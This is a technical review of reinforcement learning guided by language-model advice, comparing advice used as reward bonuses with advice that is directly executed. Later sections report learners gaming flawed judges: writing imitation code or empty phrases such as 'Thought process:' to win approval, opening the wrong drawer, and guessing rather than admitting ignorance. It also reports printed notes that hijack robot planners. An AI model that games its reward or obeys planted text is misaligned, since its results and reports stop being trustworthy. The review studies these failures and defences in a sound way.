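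Suppose the fastest route reaches the key on step 3, the door on step 6 and the goal on step 10, where the task pays 1. With a gamma of 0.9, this route is worth 0.9⁹ = 0.387, and the learner gets no reward at all until it has done everything right. Now let the software pay 0.2 for each of the first two plan steps, once each and in order. The route is then worth

0.9² × 0.2 + 0.9⁵ × 0.2 + 0.9⁹ × 1 = 0.668

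and the first reward comes on step 3, which random exploration can reach fairly often.

Suppose instead that the model wrongly puts "pick up the ball" at the start of the plan. Fetching the ball adds a four-step detour. Since the plan is ordered, a learner that skips the ball gets no bonuses. A learner that fetches it picks up the ball on step 3 and reaches the key on step 7, the door on step 10 and the goal on step 14.

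| Reward for the wrong plan | Value of the direct route | Value of the route via the ball | What the learner should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.2 per plan step | 0.387 | 0.600 | Fetch the ball |
| Bonus of 0.05 per plan step | 0.387 | 0.341 | Go directly |
| Potential of 0.2 per completed step, zero at the end | 0.387 | 0.254 | Go directly |

With the larger bonus, the learner settles on the detour and loses about a third of the task's reward in every episode. It switches to the detour when the bonus reaches about 0.077. With a potential, the detour earns nothing extra overall, although the learner may still favor it early in training.

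A plan may also wrongly list opening the door before finding the key. The learner then gets no bonus for finding the key, and gets its first bonus only after opening the door without help. The best route does not change, but the plan no longer helps with the hardest part.

Bhambri and colleagues intend their rewards to be potential-based, with a potential equal to the number of completed subgoals. However, they write the shaping reward for these plans as Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the discount factor γ. This reward is 1 whenever the learner completes a subgoal and 0 otherwise, which makes it a one-off bonus like the one in the first row. With discounting, a wrong step in the plan could therefore change the best route.

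### Checking the plan

A checker can catch the mistake of trying to open the door before getting the key. Bhambri and colleagues ask the model for one action at a time and compare each answer with a formal list of what every action requires. If the model proposes opening the door first, the software rejects the action, adds it to a list of invalid actions in the prompt, and asks again.

The checker was most useful when the model had to name individual moves. In three small grid worlds, asking directly for a complete sequence of moves almost always failed. With the checker, four older language models found valid sequences in most cases, although only GPT-3.5 solved the game with the key and door.

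Checking sometimes made plans of subgoals worse. In a larger key-and-door game, Claude Haiku reached every subgoal without the checker but only 47% of them with it, and Llama 3 8B fell from 73% to 20%. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that some models plan better when they can write the whole plan at once. If so, the problem is asking for one step at a time, and a checker that reviewed complete plans might avoid it.

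The checker also cannot determine whether a valid action is useful. Picking up a ball is valid, so the detour in the example would pass. A designer with a complete list of requirements and effects could also give it to a conventional planning program, which needs no language model. Bhambri and colleagues reply that such programs suit a narrower range of problems.

Complete plans made Q-learning much faster in all three longer games. Even a plan with only one correct subgoal helped in these games, whereas incomplete sequences of individual moves did not help PPO or A2C in the small grid worlds. This makes sense because reaching a subgoal, such as finding the key, brings the learner closer to the goal whatever route it took, while following half a list of moves may not.

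### How much to pay for uncertain subgoals

Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and Del Ser (2025), in *Large Language Models for Structured Task Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning Problems*, tested how the size of the bonus interacts with errors in the plan. Their learners receive

reward = task reward + alpha × (1 − t / t_max)

when they complete a subgoal, where t is the step on which they complete it and t_max is the longest possible episode. Quick completion therefore pays more.

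Subgoal quality varied greatly between mazes. In a small maze with a key and a locked door, Llama3-70b named the right object for 98% of subgoals. In a maze with an obstructed door, it did so for 49% and got no complete plan right in 1,000 mazes. A large alpha was harmless or even helpful where the plans were good but slowed learning where they were bad, and 0.2 was the best compromise.

Inaccurate subgoals sometimes helped. In the largest key-and-door maze, the learners trained on DeepSeek's subgoals did best, even though those subgoals were correct only 76% of the time. The wrong subgoals tended to be closer to the learner, which may have made them useful practice.

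The researchers measured each model's error rate on 1,000 mazes. They then took the correct subgoals for each training maze and replaced some with wrong ones at that rate, instead of using live advice during training. This is a convenient way to study errors, but it needs a source of correct subgoals, and anyone who has one could use it directly. The substitutions were also random, whereas a real model may make the same mistake in every similar maze.

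Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues also tested the bonuses and the sight of the subgoals separately. Learners that received the bonuses without seeing the subgoals still learned the tasks, usually a little more slowly, but those that saw the subgoals and received no bonus failed in four of the six mazes. A designer can therefore leave the subgoals out of the observation, so that the trained policy does not need a language model.

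### Progress within a subgoal

Finding a key may itself take hundreds of steps, and a bonus for picking it up gives no guidance until then. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, combine a plan with a reward program to fill this gap. In a single interaction, GPT-4o writes a list of subgoals, a function that works out the current subgoal from the state, and a function Φ that measures overall progress. The reward is

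gamma × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + a bonus if the task is complete

For the key and door, Φ might rise as the robot approaches the key, rise further once it holds the key, and then depend on its distance from the door. Because the state alone determines the subgoal, each state has only one score. This avoids the fault in Hounwanou and colleagues' formula, where a change of subgoal left the learner with an unearned reward. The formula does not reset the score at the end of an episode. But with their settings for one of the two algorithms (a limit of 500 steps and a gamma of 0.99), less than 1% of the last score would remain.

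Zhang and colleagues compared this reward with Text2Reward and with a version of ELLM that rewarded only completed subgoals. On two hard robot tasks, picking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, their method succeeded almost always, while the others succeeded less than 15% of the time. Their method also learned much faster than the ELLM version, which suggests that rewarding progress towards each subgoal was worth the extra code.

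They then removed the subtraction and gave the learner the progress score itself as the reward at every step. The learner's total reward kept rising, while its success rate rose and then fell. As with similarity rewards, a learner can get more reward by hovering near the goal than by reaching it, and the subtraction removes that incentive.

Some designers give up this protection on purpose. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) uses differences in progress to train language models on long reasoning problems, but it lets failed attempts keep the credit for how far they got. This lets a model learn even when it never succeeds, but it can also change which policy earns the most reward. Suppose one policy solves the problem half the time and otherwise makes no progress, while another always stops at 90% and never solves it. The first earns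 0.5 on average and the second earns 0.9.

### Rules inferred from play

All these methods rely on what the language model already knows, which may not fit the game. In *From Laws to Motivation*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024) give the model records of people playing Crafter. The model compares the state before and after each action to infer what the action requires, uses up and produces. It then turns these rules into code that checks whether an action makes sense in the current state.

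The learner gains 1 point the first time it takes each action under the right conditions, and loses 0.5 points the first time it tries an action with none of its conditions met. After 4 million steps, learners trained with both the reward and the penalty scored 12.3% on the game's benchmark, compared with 9.7% without the penalty and 50.5% for human experts. Chen and colleagues did not report a learner trained on the game's own achievement rewards, so it is hard to say how much the inferred rules help.

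The records fill the kind of gap that ELLM left by showing that a wooden pickaxe exists and that it takes one piece of wood and a table. They can also mislead the model. If every recorded player happened to have two pieces of wood when making the pickaxe, the model may infer that two are necessary. The learner would then get no reward for making the pickaxe with one piece, and would learn to gather more wood than it needs.

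### Comparing programs with plans

| Method | Calls to the model | What it needs besides the task description | Is the best policy preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text2Reward | One, plus repairs and comments | Named state variables | No guarantee |
| Eureka | 80 per search | Simulator code and a task metric | No guarantee, but selection uses the task metric |
| CARD | Three | Named state variables and a record of successes | No guarantee |
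| ELLM | Up to one or more per step | Captions of what the learner sees and does | No guarantee |
| Bhambri and colleagues | One per plan, or several with checking | A test for each subgoal, and a list of requirements for checking | Only if the formula includes gamma and the final potential is zero |
| Zhang and colleagues | One interaction | Named state variables | Yes, if the final potential is zero |
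| Chen and colleagues | Several per action | Records of play and named state variables | No guarantee |

Whether a method preserves the best policy depends more on the reward formula than on whether the model writes code, a plan or subgoals. A reward program can preserve the best policy by returning a potential, as Zhang and colleagues' does, while a plan can produce ordinary bonuses that change the best route.

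Most people can check a plan more easily than a program. Someone who doesn't know Python can still see that a plan for opening a door shouldn't involve a ball. A program takes longer to read, and its effect may depend on the relative size of several terms. But a plan also depends on code that detects when each step is complete, and that code can fail even if the plan is sensible. Such a failure helped stall the learner in Hounwanou and colleagues' pilot.

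Both kinds of reward usually need exact information about the state, such as the position of the key or whether the door is locked. A simulator can supply it during training even if the learner sees only images. This information is harder to get on a physical robot. When Xie and colleagues moved their trained policies to a real arm, they had to estimate object positions with a depth camera and an image-segmentation model. A learner trained on the arm itself would also need such estimates to compute its reward, and errors in them could make the reward wrong.

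## What happens when the advice is wrong, late or manipulated

Executing bad advice does immediate harm because the action affects the environment even if the agent learns nothing from it. Rewarding bad advice changes only what the agent tends to do later, but that change can remain after the adviser is removed. The table compares executing and rewarding advice for six faults.

| Fault | If the software executes the advice | If the software rewards agreement |
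|---|---|---|
| Unreadable answer | The agent needs a substitute action at once | The learner gets no bonus, unless the software fills the gap |
| One wrong recommendation | The wrong action happens, and the learner may learn from it | One estimate shifts slightly, and later tries correct it |
| Consistent bias | The agent's actions are biased until someone removes the adviser | The policy can absorb the bias and keep it without the adviser |
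| Outdated advice | The agent repeats a wrong action until the advice expires | The learner gets misplaced bonuses until the advice expires |
| Slow or missing model | The agent waits or falls back on another controller | Training slows down or loses some hints |
| Planted text | An attacker can influence the action directly | An attacker can influence rewards, but only during training |

### Unreadable answers

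If the software executes the model's advice, an unreadable answer leaves the agent without an action. The software then has to substitute one, such as the closest legal action or a fallback controller's choice, and the substitute takes effect immediately. If the software only rewards the agent for agreeing with the advice, it can discard the unreadable answer, and the agent still gets the task's own reward.

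A default bonus can have the same effect as advice when the language model gives no usable answer. In the system by Martinez and colleagues, if a whole reply is unreadable, the default bonus for Restore apparently applies to every newly compromised machine, as if the model had recommended restoring them all. Restoring a compromised machine is usually sensible, and the bonus is small. In a task without such a safe default, it would be better to give no bonus.

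If a system's only reward is a model's judgement and its software records an unreadable judgement as 0, the learner gets 0 whether it succeeded or failed.

### One wrong recommendation

*Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two small language models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, by having them choose actions for a simulated car on a highway. In one situation, the car was one second from a collision if it stayed in its lane or moved left, but four seconds from one if it moved right. The prompt told the models to change lanes in such a case, but both chose to slow down.

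If the software enforces mistaken advice to slow down, the car may crash, and later learning can't undo the crash. If the software only rewards the learner for following the advice, the car slows down only if the learner chooses to. A single mistaken reward also has little effect on the policy. For example, if a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 gets a mistaken bonus of 1 once, its estimate for that action rises by 0.1. After it tries the action 22 more times without the bonus, the remaining error is less than 0.01.

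Learners that store past steps forget more slowly. Anvar and colleagues trained one that keeps its latest 50,000 steps. Their longest runs last 50,000 steps, so it never discards a bad score. With their settings, it reuses each stored step about 60 times on average. One wrong score among 50,000 still hardly matters, but thousands that are wrong in the same direction do matter.

### A cautious adviser on the highway

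The main experiment by Anvar and colleagues shows how such a bias affects a learner when the advice is rewarded and when it is enforced. The learner was a DQN agent that observed its own speed and the time to collision in three lanes. The researchers trained it on a task called highway-fast, then tested it for 100 episodes each on that task, a similar task called highway, and a merging task.

In the reward version, the language model scored every step from 0 to 10, and the software divided the score by 10. It then combined the score s with the task's reward R, which also lies between 0 and 1, in one of three ways:

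- *Added*: R + s
- *Averaged*: 0.5 × R + 0.5 × s
- *Centred*: R + (s − 0.5), rescaled to lie between 0 and 1

The table gives the results on the two highway tasks. The learners trained for 50,000 steps. A speed score of 0 means an average of 20 metres per second or less, and 1 means 30 or more.

| Driver | Highway: no collision | Highway: speed | Highway-fast: no collision | Highway-fast: speed |
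|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner alone | 89% | 0.68 | 79% | 0.64 |
| Gemma in control | 91% | 0.07 | 94% | 0.05 |
| Qwen in control | 87% | 0.23 | 72% | 0.26 |
| Learner, Gemma's score added | 95% | 0.23 | 91% | 0.22 |
| Learner, Gemma's score averaged | 99% | 0.26 | 96% | 0.21 |
| Learner, Gemma's score centred | 97% | 0.22 | 96% | 0.20 |
| Learner, Qwen's score added | 91% | 0.32 | 89% | 0.26 |
| Learner, Qwen's score averaged | 57% | 0.78 | 57% | 0.73 |
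| Learner, Qwen's score centred | 80% | 0.70 | 79% | 0.60 |

Both prompts specified about 30 metres per second when safe, but with Gemma in control the car averaged about 20.5 on highway-fast. Learners trained on Gemma's scores drove at about 22 in tests with no language model present, still much slower than the learner alone.

More training did not correct the slow driving. With Gemma's score added to the reward, the speed score on highway-fast was 0.23 after 20,000 steps and 0.22 after 50,000. This makes sense if slow driving earns the most under the combined reward. To correct it, a designer would have to remove Gemma's scores and train the learner further. If the language model is in control instead, replacing it ends the bias immediately.

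The scores were so large that the earlier limit on lost return offered little protection. With a discount factor of 0.98, that limit is 1 / (1 − 0.98) = 50, which is also the maximum return from the task itself.

In theory, the three formulas set the same goal, even though Qwen's results seem to show that averaging is more dangerous than adding. The centred reward runs from −0.5 to 1.5 before rescaling. Adding 0.5 and then halving the result gives (R + s) / 2, which is the averaged reward. The added reward is twice the averaged reward, and doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

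Yet on highway-fast, the success rate was 57% with Qwen's averaged scores and 79% with its centred scores. With 100 test episodes, chance in the tests alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Either the code differs from the published formulas, or results vary widely between training runs. Anvar and colleagues report a single random seed for the learner without advice, and they don't report the spread between runs for any method.

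The three formulas can therefore serve as rough repetitions of one experiment. Gemma's scores produced slow driving all three times, so its bias probably carried over. Qwen's speed scores on highway-fast ranged from 0.26 to 0.73, too widely to say much about its effect. The 57% is also below the 72% for Qwen in control, although the paper's abstract says the combined methods consistently fall between the learner alone and the language model alone.

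Another weakness of the comparison between control and reward is that the driving prompt included the time to collision in all three lanes, while the scoring prompt gave only the car's speed and the centre lane. Before a lane change, the scorer therefore had no information about the lane the car was about to enter. Slow drivers also have an advantage in the simulator, because the other cars pull ahead and leave them an emptier road.

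### Behaviour that the adviser overrates

If the software executes the advice, the adviser's mistakes do harm when the situations that trigger them come up. If the advice is used as a reward, training also makes the learner do more of whatever the adviser overrates, so a behaviour that was rare at first can become the learner's main strategy.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg, with a vision-language model judging success. The arm collected more and more reward during training but never completed the task. Such models often judged the task complete too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the object.

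This problem can occur even when the success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) further trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera images against a written instruction. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

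| Source of the reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| The simulator's own check | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The effect also appeared on a real robot arm, where the starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials and the policies trained on Robometer did so in 24.2%.

Robometer scored a success above an attempt that used the wrong drawer only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. It would still have passed an ordinary accuracy test. Most failures achieved little and were easy to recognise, so it scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time.

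Luo and colleagues explain the growth in both outcomes with a standard result about training that penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point:

new share of an attempt ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt got the average score for its type and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to about 29% of attempts, and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to about 23%. Wrong-drawer attempts would increase even though successes score highest, because both score well above the other failures.

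The formula also suggests a test to run before training. The designer runs the starting policy, labels its attempts, and checks whether a particular mistake scores higher on average than the attempts it could replace. The test predicted the outcome in all nine of the paper's studies, and seven of the predictions were made before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, the test predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube, and the rate of that mistake rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, it predicted no increase, and the mistake disappeared.

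The repair in the table's last row works in a simulator. After each attempt, the software puts every object that the instruction does not name back in its original place, then re-renders and scores the new images. This removes the credit for moving the wrong drawer. The starting policy's wrong-drawer attempts then scored 0.19 on average, below the average of 0.27 for all attempts, so training no longer favoured them.

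### False approval and missed approval

Several studies find that rewarding bad behaviour harms learning more than failing to reward good behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) reported this for robot learning before language models were commonly used for advice. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found it with rewards based on the similarity between an instruction and the agent's behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, their agents got rewards for falling off cliffs. Across three games, agents trained with two such rewards scored 41% and 49% below a learner that sought novelty. Both did worse than plain PPO, which used no such reward and scored 28% below the same learner.

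Huang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of error separately. In one version they removed some correct rewards, and in another they added small, one-off rewards in the wrong places, which did more damage.

Suppose a checker makes random errors, approving 40% of wrong answers and rejecting 10% of correct ones, and each approval earns a reward of 1. A correct answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.4, a difference of 0.5. If the two error rates are swapped, the averages are 0.6 and 0.1, and the difference is still 0.5. The learner has about the same reason to prefer correct answers in both cases.

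*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested 25 combinations of random error rates on a programming task. The best reward was 0.896 with 50% missed approvals and 5% false approvals, and 0.878 with the rates reversed. According to the paper, such differences do not establish that either kind of error is generally preferable, because they come from a single seed.

Whether the learner can learn to trigger the error matters more. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic with deliberately flawed checkers. One checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The learner began writing imitation computer code with invented results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the word was "Certainly", the learner put it in front of a mostly proper calculation, and its accuracy levelled off below what it would have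 reached with a correct checker.

Another checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first nearly all correct answers were in English. This only delayed learning, and one model went on to improve after it switched to answering in Chinese.

Egashira and colleagues found that a checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to the result. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse performance. Using a correct checker on one step in ten restored most of the accuracy where learning had levelled off, but they had to use it on every second step where accuracy had collapsed.

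In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach a similar conclusion from 58 studies of language-model training. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false approvals that the learner can trigger may stop learning or reverse it. Most of these studies concern mathematics, and nearly all that train a learner use a Qwen model, so the pattern may not hold as clearly for robots or network defence.

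Language models also tend to make the more dangerous error, which is accepting wrong answers. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a language model that checked answers to a set of olympiad problems caught only 9–13% of the wrong ones. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), learners scored 1 for an answer that a language-model judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". At the start, the judge accepted 70–80% of their answers, many of them wrong. Guessing therefore scored higher on average than "I don't know", and the learners stopped saying it.

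A stricter judge reduces the problem. *VLAW* (2026) counts a robot's attempt as a success only if the vision-language model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced false approvals in a small hand-labelled sample. Gumbsch and colleagues have a second model rewrite the judge's instructions, using three to ten demonstrations, and choose the version that maximises

share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes approved

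Because successes carry so little weight, a judge that always answers no scores 1 out of a possible 1.01. The search sometimes got stuck on this solution, so it was repeated from different starting points.

Tuning a judge on few examples can also make it look more accurate than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software projects used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

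### Advice that was right earlier

If advice to restore a server stays in force after the server is clean, an override loses a point each time it forces the action, and the learner cannot try anything else there. If the advice only adds a small bonus, a learner that has experienced the penalty has little reason to keep restoring the server. The system by Martinez and colleagues replaces expired advice with weak default bonuses, worth at most a tenth of the full bonus.

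A judge can become outdated even if the task stays the same, because the learner's behaviour changes. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak language model but only 17% from a stronger one. That measurement did not involve reinforcement learning, but a learner's mistakes could similarly become harder to catch as it improves during training. The test by Luo and colleagues can detect only mistakes that the starting policy already makes, so it would miss any new ones that training creates. Designers therefore need to check the judge periodically against the learner's current behaviour.

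### A slow or missing model

GPT-4.1 took 1.6 seconds for each decision in the heat pump experiment. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 48 metres in that time, so the advice would be based on outdated road conditions. Tests in simulation may hide this problem because a simulator can pause until the model replies. If the model does not reply at all, the agent needs a fallback controller. The learner is a poor fallback if the adviser has made most of its decisions.

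When advice is given as a reward bonus, the agent can act without waiting for the language model. If the language model is unavailable during training, the agent learns from the task's reward alone. An outage after training has no effect.

Slow models can still make learning harder. To save time, Gumbsch and colleagues query their language model only at the end of each episode, which makes the rewards sparse and late. More experience can make up for this, but robots collect experience slowly.

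### Planted text

An attacker may be able to influence a model's advice by putting text where the model will read it, such as on a sign or in a log file. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed printed notes on a table where a robot was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables. Three vision-language models received photographs of the scene and planned the robot's next move. The notes had the intended effect in more than a quarter of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and much less often with Qwen3-VL-32B.

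No robot carried out these plans, but a system that executes its adviser's recommendations would have. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene, checking the plan with a second query, and masking the text each reduced the problem substantially. These defences may also prevent a robot from reading labels it needs.

*Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested planted text on 12 models, including some newer ones. The planted text worked especially well when the model had to make a judgement or give practical guidance. Rewarding advice and enforcing it both depend on such answers, so both are exposed to this attack.

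Neither study trained a learner, so we can only infer how planted text would affect a reward bonus. The text would have to be present during training, and the learner would have to choose the rewarded action itself. The limit on how much harm a bonus can do applies to malicious advice too. But if the bonuses are large enough to change the policy, removing the text afterwards will not change it back, whereas an attack through executed advice normally ends when the text is removed.

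The designer can also restrict what an attacker can write. Martinez and colleagues send their adviser a description that software generates from the network's state. An intruder can affect which machines appear compromised but has little opportunity to insert their own text.

A learner that produces text can manipulate the judge without any attacker. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that language-model judges sometimes approve empty phrases such as "Thought process:". According to Gupta and Joshi, when a learner was trained with such a judge, about 94% of its answers turned into that phrase.

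### The learner's own mistakes

Even perfect advice, given as a reward, cannot stop the learner from taking a harmful action, because the reward arrives after the action. In the highway study, after 20,000 training steps, the learner crashed in 36–38% of test episodes without advice and 5–7% with Gemma's score added. But these tests came after training, so they exclude the crashes that happened while the learner was exploring, which would have been actual collisions on a real road.

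When Gemma was in control, it needed no training and crashed in 6–9% of episodes on the two highway tasks. Executing imperfect advice can therefore be safer at first than letting an untrained learner explore. However, only a shield with an accurate model of the hazards can rule out a crash.

In network defence, Martinez and colleagues point out that an untrained defender can also seriously disrupt services for ordinary users before it learns to behave reasonably. Their bonus may shorten this period, but it does not block any harmful actions. Training the defender in a simulator is what protects users.

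## Experiments that compare rewarding advice with enforcing it

Researchers used human advisers to compare rewarding advice with enforcing it years before language models could give useful advice. Most of the evidence since then also comes from advisers that are not language models, so it applies only indirectly to systems such as *Ask the Expert*.

### Human approval as advice

In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) had a person watch an agent and give it positive or negative feedback. They fitted a function H(s, a) to this feedback to predict how strongly the person would approve of action a in state s. They then used H to help a new learner, which trained on the task's own reward with SARSA, an on-policy algorithm related to Q-learning.

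The task was a version of mountain car, the hill-climbing task from the GuidedSAC experiments. Each step costs 1 point, so a score of −100 means that the car took about 100 steps. They tried eight ways of using H, with at least 30 runs of 500 episodes for each. Four of them worked well enough to return in a second study, Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, which gave them names:

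- *Reward shaping* adds β × H(s, a) to the reward.
- *Action biasing* adds β × H(s, a) to the learner's estimate Q(s, a), but only while the learner is choosing an action.
- *Control sharing* executes the action with the highest H with probability β, and otherwise lets the learner choose.
- *Q augmentation* adds β × H(s, a) to Q(s, a) both when the learner chooses and when it updates its estimates.

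Here β sets the strength of the advice. In the first study, it shrank by 2% after each episode, halving in about 34 episodes, except in Q augmentation.

Action biasing earned the most reward over the 500 episodes, and control sharing came second. The ranking was the same whether H came from a typical trainer or from the best of 19. Only action biasing and control sharing earned more than an agent that followed the best trainer's H throughout. Reward shaping also beat plain SARSA, but by a smaller margin than those two methods.

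The other four methods did worse. A learner given H as an extra input did worse than plain SARSA. Potential-based shaping, with the highest H in each state as the potential, had the least influence of all eight methods. Knox and Stone suspect that a person's approval mostly indicates which action is better in a given state, and gives little information about which states are better. A potential defined only over states cannot use information about which action is better.

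The starting values of Q also affected the results. Plain SARSA did best when all its estimates started at 0, which is higher than any true value in this task. But with that start, trying an action lowers its estimate, so a learner that follows advice soon rates the recommended actions below the ones it has not tried. Nearly every advice method worked better when the estimates started at about −120.

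### A second task

In the 2012 study, Knox and Stone repeated the mountain car test and added cart pole, in which the learner earns 1 point for every step it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. They counted a method as a full success only if it beat both plain SARSA and H alone, over the whole run and at the end.

Action biasing and control sharing succeeded fully on both tasks. Q augmentation also succeeded fully on cart pole, but earned significantly less reward than the first two. Reward shaping made no significant difference on that task, even with the best weight tested. Action biasing and control sharing, which change only the choice of action, also worked best when β was too high or too low.

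The fork example shows why this might happen. Suppose a person's approval is worth 5 points for the bridge and nothing for the path. Under reward shaping, the learner comes to value the bridge at 3.6 + 5 = 8.6. Under action biasing, the learner adds the 5 only when choosing, so it also crosses the bridge but still values it at 3.6. If the advice then stops, and occasional exploration has already taught both learners the value of the path, the learner trained with action biasing switches to the path at once. With a learning rate of 0.1, the one trained with reward shaping crosses the bridge five more times before it unlearns enough of the bonus to switch.

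Q augmentation, which partly rewards advice and partly enforces it, performed better than one kind of method and worse than the other. It is nearly the same as the 2003 technique of assigning potentials to state-action pairs, so it has a theoretical guarantee about the best policy, but it did not learn the fastest.

These results favour advice that acts on the learner's choices, which is a broader category than enforcement. Control sharing overrides the learner's choices at random moments. Action biasing is much gentler, because a large enough difference in the learner's own estimates outweighs the advice. The tasks were also very small by current standards, and one author trained the H for cart pole.

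In a final experiment, the person gave feedback while the learner was training. The software set β according to how recently the person had given feedback in similar situations, so old advice faded and new advice took effect quickly. Both action methods earned more than plain SARSA, although three runs per condition were too few to establish statistical significance.

### Feedback as evidence about the best action

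*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) argued that even action biasing misuses feedback, because it first converts "right" and "wrong" into points. Someone has to decide how many points a "right" is worth, and a number that suits one task may not suit another. The paper's method, Advise, instead treats each label as evidence about which action is best.

Let C be the probability that a label is correct, and let Δ be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. On these labels alone, the probability that the action is best is

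C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8, one "right" label gives an action a 0.80 probability of being best, and two give it 0.94. The software multiplies each action's probability from the labels by the learner's own probability for that action, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose either the bridge or the path is best, and the bridge has two "right" labels while the path has none. If experience has made the learner 90% sure that the path is best, it still takes the bridge 64% of the time. Once it is 99% sure, it takes the bridge 14% of the time. The advice therefore loses influence as the learner gathers evidence, without a schedule for phasing it out.

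The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for a language model. A model that is wrong about the bridge once will probably be wrong about it every time. After ten "right" labels, the formula would give the bridge odds of about a million to one, although the last nine labels add little information to the first.

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three of the earlier methods in small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger, over 500 runs of 300 episodes each. A program simulated the human teacher, labelling every action correctly in the ideal case and half of the actions with 80% accuracy in the moderate case. The table gives each method's gain in total reward over the same learner without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible reward.

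| Method | Pac-Man, ideal | Frogger, ideal | Pac-Man, moderate | Frogger, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Advise scored highest in three of the four columns. Surprisingly, control sharing, one of the two methods that did best for Knox and Stone, did worse than reward shaping in all four. It also did worse than reward shaping in both games under two further conditions, one with rare feedback and one with feedback that was right only 55% of the time. Its worst score was −2.87, in Pac-Man. The text attributes that score to the unreliable feedback, although the published table's headings and settings contradict each other for these two conditions. Overriding the agent too often for the quality of the advice can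 evidently do more harm than a badly chosen reward.

In Frogger, reward shaping sent the learner into endless loops when the reward for a "right" label was above 1 and the feedback was rare or unreliable. In Pac-Man, a reward of 100 was usable because the ghost chased the learner out of its loops.

The comparison favours Advise somewhat because it was given the true value of C, while the other methods kept the settings that had worked best with perfect feedback. A poor estimate of C can remove most of the benefit. When the labels were 80% accurate but C was set to 55%, Advise did little better than learning without feedback.

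### Four routes in network defence

*A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah, August 2025) compared four ways of giving the same adviser's recommendations to PPO learners in CC2, the simulated network that Martinez and colleagues later used. The adviser was another reinforcement-learning agent, trained for 100 episodes so that its advice would help early on but the learners could surpass it. Each method had 10 runs of 500 episodes.

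| Route | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Match bonus | 2.5 for the recommended action, 1.0 for another action on the same machine | No noticeable gain |
| Mask | At first, only the recommended action | Started near 50, fell to about 40 as the mask faded |
| Auxiliary loss | At first, training only towards the recommended action | Reached the adviser's level by about episode 20 |
| Hint in the observation | The recommended action as extra input | No noticeable gain |

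Plain PPO reached the adviser's level at about episode 110 and scored about 60 by episode 500. (The benchmark's original score never exceeds 0, so Tholl and colleagues must have shifted or rescaled it.)

A mask that allows only the recommended action overrides the learner, so the high starting score of 50 measures how well the adviser plays. The fall to 40 as the mask was removed shows that the learner had not fully learned the actions it had been forced to take. When the mask instead allowed every action on the recommended machine, the learner started with a lower score, but its score fell less as the mask was removed.

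With the auxiliary loss, by contrast, the untrained policy still chose the actions, so the first episodes went badly. But the policy itself changed quickly and kept its new behaviour after the adviser's influence ended. The method's advantage over plain PPO was gone by about episode 180.

Bad advice is unlikely to explain why the bonus failed, because the learners with an auxiliary loss improved quickly by copying the same adviser. The bonus also wasn't obviously too small. If it was on the same scale as the reported scores, a learner that agreed with the adviser on 25 steps earned 62.5, about as much as a trained defender earned from the task in a whole episode.

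### Mask and loss with a language model

In their September 2025 study, Tholl and colleagues tried to combine the mask's good early performance with the smooth handover of the auxiliary loss. They first tested three combinations with a reinforcement-learning agent as the adviser, which needed much less compute than a language model.

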